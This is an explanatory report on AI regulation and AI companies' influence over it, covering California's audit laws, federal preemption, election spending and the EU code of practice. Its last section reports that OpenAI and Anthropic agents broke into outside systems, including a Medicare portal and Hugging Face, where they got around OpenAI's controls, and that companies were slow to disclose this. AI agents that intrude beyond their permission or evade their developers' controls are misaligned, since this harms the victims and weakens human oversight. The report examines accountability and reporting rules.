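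Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report specified critical incidents and protect whistleblowers who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The law drops SB 1047's liability for harm and its shutdown requirement. The most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The fine for a violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a developer's revenue, so bad publicity would probably worry a developer more.

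### Registering auditors without requiring audits

Legislators removed the audit provisions from SB 53, but weaker ones became law a year later. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

McNerney's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The final law drops that clear defence and creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. An audit can still help reduce a company's liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

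AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register. Auditors may not have financial or other interests that would impair their objectivity, evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. Bauer-Kahan's 2025 text would have opened registration by January 2027, but the final law starts in January 2029.

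Neither law requires developers to be audited. Bauer-Kahan said the public "cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", but developers can still rely on their own assessments unless another law requires an audit. The new rules affect only auditors and the developers who choose to hire them.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. The bills did not oblige OpenAI to do anything, so it gave up little by supporting them. But its support does not show regulatory capture, since a company may back a law because the law is sensible, requires little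 of the company, or is better than the likely alternative.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill that required developers to be able to shut down their models. The order does not require the auditors or the kill switch, so developers still have time to lobby over both.

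Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have independent audits. California has detailed rules for auditors but does not guarantee them customers, as the Illinois requirement does. A developer would not necessarily have to use a California-registered auditor for an Illinois audit, because California's registry covers audits of compliance with California's own laws.

### Washington against the states

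Developers that dislike state laws can also ask Congress to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of the ban then failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill, and in December 2025 Trump acted without Congress.

His executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. The order also directed White House officials to draft a federal law that would displace state rules, except in areas such as child safety and states' own purchases of AI.

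The executive order makes it riskier for states to pass AI laws, especially small states that rely on federal grants and cannot easily afford a long lawsuit. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) overstates the order's effect by describing it as a ban on state AI regulation. A president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, and California passed SB 813 and AB 1405 nine months after the order.

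By the November 2026 elections, Congress had still not decided whether to preempt state AI laws. TechCrunch described the issue at the time as a main point of contention between the political committees funded by AI interests (relayed in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Any preemption bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again with Democrats in control.

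Supporters of a single national law argue that a developer cannot sensibly train a different model for each state. This argument is weaker when state laws require similar things, as rules on publishing a safety framework tend to. The effect of preemption on safety depends mostly on what replaces the state laws. The mandatory national requirements OpenAI has proposed could be stricter than SB 53, while preemption without a federal standard would leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

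### Two rival funds

AI industry donors spent heavily on the congressional elections, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light national rules in place of state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the donations to Public First's committee, Public First Action, came from Anthropic. The spending totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), which uses Public First's own figure for the group's total.

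| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. It did badly in close races. Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina after committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, and two Republicans it backed for the House, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost.

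Leading the Future's best-known success was against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for the House in June. The group spent $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. He lost, and blamed AI "oligarchs". Since Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, the result is poor evidence that spending decided the race.

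Both networks concentrated on primaries, in which few people vote and many candidates are little known. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general elections. The Intercept attributes the retreat to public hostility towards AI and data centres. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a New York Times report that Brockman also decided in September not to give the network another $25 million.

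The donors also gave money through channels other than these committees. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mostly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that can run issue ads without naming its donors.

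The spending may have been meant mainly to discourage AI safety bills, so counting winners may not show whether it worked. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers so that they wouldn't take up AI safety at all. Bills that were never introduced because of such pressure would be hard to count. But the campaign against Bores did not deter everyone, since California passed its audit laws less than three months after he lost.

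Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House and will have a vote on preemption. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him. Anthropic, Public First's largest known donor, had obtained changes to SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53. That relationship deserves scrutiny, though Wiener wrote both bills before Public First spent anything on his campaign, and SB 1047 was stricter than Anthropic wanted.

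### An accord nobody can enforce

On 29 September 2026 executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. Trump said he would appoint someone to supervise the arrangement and called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (Mondaq, 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, contrasts the meeting with Newsom's work on new AI laws that same week. It says the executives endorsed a federal vision that favours self-regulation over government oversight.

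The accord's promise of an external auditor goes beyond SB 53, which does not require one. But it gives the public no legal right to see the auditor's findings or to object if the auditor is too close to the company. California's rules on auditor independence would help only if the auditor was also checking compliance with California law. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to act against a company that advertised its audits and then did not have any. A company that quietly dropped its auditor and made no claims about audits would be less exposed to such action.

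Even an unenforceable accord can affect legislation. In interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), some experts worried that companies' voluntary commitments set the agenda for later rules. Legislators may copy these commitments because they are convenient and the industry has already accepted them. But legislators can also use them to raise minimum requirements, since a company that has promised an external audit will find it awkward to call a compulsory one impossible.

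### Brussels: the code and the delay

In Brussels, companies' access to officials is easier to document because senior members of the European Commission have to register their meetings. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that 77% of these officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, were with industry. One of their interviewees said companies had tried to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and raise the computing threshold at which a model counts as advanced. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to and shareholder in the French developer Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from some of the Act's requirements.

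The AI Act sets general duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts published three drafts of the code between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version in July 2025. Around a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups could comment. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, complained that the main developers also had separate workshops with the experts.

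Birhane and colleagues say that each stage diluted the code until protections for human rights became optional. This describes the third draft fairly well. The second draft required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of additional risks for them to consider. The final code requires them to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But it also requires them to follow a process for identifying other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, though they have a lot of discretion in that process.

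The code also kept a requirement that developers of the most powerful models have independent evaluators test them, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Both exceptions leave room for abuse, but the requirement is still stronger than anything in SB 53. Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal suggests that the industry did not write the code for itself.

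Companies got more of what they wanted from the 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended several EU digital rules and entered into force on 27 July. It delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The Omnibus also banned AI tools that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

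In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives asked for a two-year pause, and the 16-month delay gave them most of it. The Commission said companies needed more time because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. That was true, and companies would have struggled to prepare without finished standards. But a delay also helps companies that hope for further cuts to the rules, and companies took part in writing the standards. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected that some were deliberately slowing that work. If so, industry helped create the reason for the delay, but one interviewee's suspicion is weak evidence.

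### Measuring influence

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about industry influence on AI policy, mostly with American experts in government, universities and advocacy groups. They didn't contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees thought American AI policy was not captured by industry, though many worried about how much influence companies had. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, as an important channel. Direct advocacy came up in 13.

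The study's interviews with experts help explain how lobbying works, because much of it happens at dinners and private meetings that leave no record. They can't show how often those meetings change a law. The researchers chose the experts partly through their own contacts and interviewed them before California had passed any frontier AI law.

Counts of lobbyists are more precise but are even weaker evidence of results, because they treat lobbyists who fail the same as those who succeed. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of people lobbying the US government on AI rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them.

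*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea of information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that others cannot match. The study used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 written comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from companies. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did.

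Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. This finding is narrower than it may sound, because a company's advantage often consists of unpublished knowledge about its own models, which it can assert without citing anything. Companies can also leave the legal arguments to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did. The researchers did not compare the comments with the rules that followed. They also write in their discussion that businesses cited their own research most often, but according to their results, 40% of the works universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses.

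Birhane and colleagues defined 27 ways in which companies can capture policy and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The arguments that most often accompanied these instances included claims that regulation stifles innovation and that it harms the national interest. The researchers say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. Their count partly reflects what journalists choose to cover, and it includes disputes over whether companies broke copyright or labour law, which do not necessarily show that companies changed the law.

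Comparing successive versions of a bill comes closest to showing how lobbying influenced it, because it shows which words changed and often who had objected to them. It misses anything lobbyists persuaded a legislator to leave out of the first draft.

### Applying the test to two decisions

California's 2024 law on training data, AB 2013, comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture, which requires that policy shift away from the public interest and that industry deliberately cause the shift.

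The bill was meant to let the public learn what data developers had used to train AI systems. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces how it changed. Opponents first complained that its terms were vague and that it protected trade secrets too little. Committee amendments then lowered the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". After more lobbying, the Senate version let developers give the number of data points in general ranges and exempted some uses, such as systems that operate aircraft. In response to further criticism, legislators limited the law to generative AI and to a system's original developer.

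The law's purpose is clear enough to test the charge of regulatory capture, which would fail if a high-level summary told people what they needed to know. Companies and their associations asked for a less demanding law at several stages, and the text became less demanding each time, which fits Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the influence be repeated. Some of the changes may also have served the public, since protecting trade secrets is a legitimate aim, but a summary that protects every secret may be too vague to be useful.

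This is weak capture, because the public still learns more than it would without the law. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, in The Regulatory Review, questions whether such a result counts as a benefit to industry. A company whose lobbying reduces the cost of a law is better off than if it had not lobbied, but worse off than if there were no law. For AB 2013, the relevant comparison is with the bill as introduced, because the lobbying changed that version.

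Nobody has shown that lobbying caused Newsom's veto of SB 1047, although three of the largest AI companies lobbied against the safety bill, which the legislature had passed by a wide margin. Pelosi and some academics also opposed the bill, while Anthropic leaned towards it. Newsom's stated reason could have been sincere, and a year later he signed a law that imposed new duties on the same companies. Carpenter and Moss compare such accusations of industry influence to suspecting a son of murder because neighbours heard him argue with his father shortly before the father died. The argument would justify an investigation but not a conviction. Records of what Newsom's staff discussed with the companies could still change the judgment about the veto.

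### Do safety rules protect the giants?

Critics of AI laws often say that large developers want regulation because small rivals cannot afford to comply. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology companies promote standards that match their own internal practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to meet them. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues made a similar point. SB 53 partly fits this argument, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before California required them.

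But the frontier laws mostly spare small companies. SB 1047 covered models that cost at least $100 million, and the fullest duties in SB 53 start at $500 million in revenue. Another interviewee said that talk of regulatory barriers made no sense for developers who spend a billion dollars on a training run. Writing and publishing a safety framework costs them very little by comparison. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that large technology companies trying to keep rivals out have more often exploited existing rules than sought new ones. The risk to smaller companies would grow if legislators lowered the thresholds or required expensive audits of everyone.

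Companies that oppose regulation also have a reason to accuse others of regulatory capture. The LessWrong page *Reverse Regulatory Capture* uses that term for an industry warning about capture to avoid regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate warnings, citing Andreessen Horowitz among others. The firm later became one of the main funders of Leading the Future. A self-interested accusation can still be correct, but so far the largest developers have gained more from weaker laws than from strict ones.

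Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared weak rules or none. They reported that companies regularly told officials that regulation would make America lose an AI race with China. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* relays the same argument from critics of stricter rules. The history of the texts supports the interviewees' fear. SB 1047 lost its oversight division, SB 53 lost its audits, AB 2013 lost much of its detail, and the EU delayed its high-risk duties by 16 months. Warnings about competition were only one of the arguments behind these changes, and they can rarely be separated from complaints about cost or vague drafting.

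The warning that regulation would help China sometimes has merit. Chinese developers are close behind, and a rule that kept an American model off the market for a year would help them. But people can cite rivalry with China to support almost any policy. Washington cites it to justify restricting chip exports, and Nvidia cited it to argue for loosening those restrictions. To judge the warning in a particular case, legislators need to know which duty would delay a developer and for how long. In its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic at least named the provisions it wanted changed and explained why, so legislators could accept some requests and reject others.

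## What firms disclosed when their AI agents entered outside systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, such as by visiting websites or running programs. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered computer systems without permission, mostly while the companies were training or testing them. The companies held the records of their agents' actions, so they could learn of an intrusion before the victim did and choose when to disclose it. Both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that telling victims was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

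### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered Services Australia's statistics portal, which academics normally use for aggregated data. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent also read non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said these held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

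OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face breach in July. Its security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it sent an email at 2.42 a.m. to an address for security tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* compiles this timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November at a senator's request.

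The delay was 83 days in Australian time, from 19 June, when the agent entered the portal, to 10 September. Counting from the American date of entry, 18 June, gives 84 days but mixes the two countries' time zones.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner" and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

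Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on the aggregator HeadTopics. No other source here gives the timing. The article does not say whether Altman knew by then that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government system. If he did, he met Marles knowing about a breach that Marles did not know about.

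### What the government did with the news

The Australian government was also slow to respond. Services Australia's security staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident only on 19 September. The email had gone to a public tip-off address, which is a sensible place to report an ordinary software flaw but was a poor way to tell a government that a foreign company's agent had broken into one of its systems.

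Once officials knew about the incident, they also wanted to control when it became public. On 18 September a member of the responsible minister's staff saw news reports that OpenAI was publishing other incidents and asked whether this one would be next. The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, agreed that it would be good to find out. He later texted someone in the minister's office that he would seek agreement that OpenAI "will not put anything in public domain" about Medicare without mutual consent.

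Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, two weeks after the email. The agency was still checking its logs against what OpenAI had reported, which is a fair reason to wait a few days. The risk that an announcement would attract other attackers to the portal was a weaker reason after 15 September, because the portal was offline.

### How the other cases compare

Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, was attacked on 11–13 July and noticed before OpenAI did. It announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and said so the next day. It later explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents had been taking part in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret, though it might have concealed its own role.

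Altman thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership on this". *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" and objected that Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion itself. A company that announces its own incident can choose the wording most people hear first, even if it no longer controls the timing.

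Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In September, Google confirmed events from May. Anthropic's agents also submitted incomplete US visa applications. Officials have little reason to suspect an AI company when they receive an unfinished form, so the government probably would not have identified the source unless Anthropic told it.

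The table counts days from the event, with a range where the date is known only to the month.

| Incident | Developer discovers it | Victim hears from developer | Public hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 43–54 | 83 (84 by the usual dates) | 97 |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9 | Unknown; the victim had found it by day 5 | 5 from Hugging Face, 10 from OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | 91–120 from the earliest test |
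| Events of May (Google) | Unknown | Unknown | 93–152 |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The public heard soonest in the one case where the victim is known to have detected the intrusion itself, but there are too few cases to establish a pattern. Missing details could also change the comparison. For example, Anthropic may have told the three organisations weeks before it told everyone else, which would make its record much better than it looks in the last column.

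Outsiders also forced OpenAI to disclose another incident. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

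On 16 September OpenAI published six incident reports and a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment, its term for model behaviour that departs from the intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The company had discovered at least three of the incidents on 25 May, 114 days earlier, according to dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported similar incidents months after they happened.

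### Which reasons for delay hold up

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". This is a good explanation for some of the delay, since OpenAI could not report intrusions before it found them. It was using about 7,000 chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of records for incidents.

That explanation is weak for the weeks after 12 August, because by then OpenAI knew which system its agent had entered. Services Australia, if told, could have begun checking its own logs and taken the portal offline. Kwon accepted that it would have been better to "inform even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said OpenAI had recently alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, because it now monitors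 its agents in real time. If OpenAI had acted as quickly once it documented the Medicare incident, Services Australia would have known by 14 August.

Security is a better reason to delay telling the public about an incident, because describing a flaw before its owner has repaired it could help other attackers. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, therefore avoids strict publication deadlines. But the same concern is a reason to tell the owner immediately. OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government system for at least 29 days while the government, unaware of it, could not fix it.

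Companies seldom cite liability as a reason for delaying notice to victims, though their lawyers must consider it, because a notice can become evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics. A delay caused by fear of liability does not benefit the victim. Legislators can reduce that fear by treating companies that report promptly more leniently, which HeadTopics says Australia is expected to do.

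Protecting its reputation is the worst reason for a company to delay disclosure, and delay may not protect it. Australian politicians were angrier about OpenAI's silence than about the leaked statistics. No direct evidence shows that OpenAI delayed to protect its image. Kwon said staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI's email to a security inbox is consistent with that account, but the account does not explain why OpenAI took a month to send it.

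Under its September framework, OpenAI aims to publish reports on simple incidents within six business days and on those that need a little more investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may need to notify a third party, have no deadline, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. An intrusion into somebody else's system is therefore likely to have no reporting deadline. Kwon's promise in October to notify victims immediately would help them, but it sets no deadline for a public report.

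### What outside investigators could see

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in the Hugging Face attack. It reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Counting them required OpenAI's internal records, which METR had no legal right to see, so it presumably depended on OpenAI's cooperation. An investigator without that right can check a company's account of an incident it has admitted, but cannot search the company's records for others.

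Outside researchers found the German wiki and rebuilt its deleted pages from the site's edit history, which let them publish without OpenAI's permission. This method works only when agents leave public traces, and the agents in the Medicare portal left none.

Services Australia used its own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI claimed. OpenAI offered a briefing and "supporting evidence". The government published the recommendations of its rapid review but withheld the findings and the report itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. National security could justify removing technical details, but probably not withholding every finding about when officials and OpenAI should have acted.

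### Who can compel disclosure in the United States

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law defines involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Reading health statistics without permission falls well outside these definitions.

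The Hugging Face attack comes closer to being reportable under SB 53 because the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but the incident would also have had to meet the law's conditions on deception and catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". Even when SB 53 does apply, firms report to the state, and their reports are exempt from public records requests.

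Employees could tell the authorities before their employer does. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report that they reasonably believe their company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel.

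These protections would have been little use to an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Services Australia. The breach was probably too small to count as a catastrophic danger, and a foreign agency is not among the recipients the law lists. OpenAI's *Raising concerns policy* treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct. This rule can help protect trade secrets and customers' private data, but it also leaves the decision to warn a victim with the company.

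The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from companies, and an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. The agency normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it might learn much about undisclosed incidents without telling the victims.

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and told it to report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Public reports up to early December show no proposal from it for mandatory incident reporting. OpenAI had said in September that it was developing ways to report incidents to the US government, so the force may receive voluntary reports whatever it recommends. As intelligence chief, Clayton is well placed to compare incidents with foreign cyberattacks, but he may also classify what he learns,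 as officials did with the benchmark for frontier models.

### European and Australian rules

OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which already sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. The reports go to European and national authorities, not the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the German wiki incident fits neither category well. It is also unclear whether a developer would have to report a breach of an Australian system.

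The European Commission can request information from developers without waiting for a report. It sent such requests in August 2026, the month it gained power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can fine a developer that ignores one or gives misleading answers. A parliamentary hearing has less power over a foreign executive. Altman declined to appear in Sydney and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). But officials need to know roughly what to ask about, which is difficult if only the developer knows an incident happened.

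Australia has promised to go further. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review and said they included mandatory reporting by AI companies. But the review only recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

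The Australian government also wants a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Another proposal would make it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed. OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon said a legal framework would set "clear expectations", and it would also bind competitors that currently disclose nothing.

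*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. A definition like this would cover many more of the 2026 cases than SB 53 does, but officials would also receive many reports about minor mistakes.

The starting point of the deadline matters as much as its length. A five-day limit counted from discovery would have brought the Medicare notice forward to about 17 August, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. OpenAI found the breach by searching its records, and a developer that never searched would have nothing to report, so the limit would also reward companies that don't look. If Australia penalises late reports without requiring developers to monitor their agents, the most careful companies could face the most penalties.
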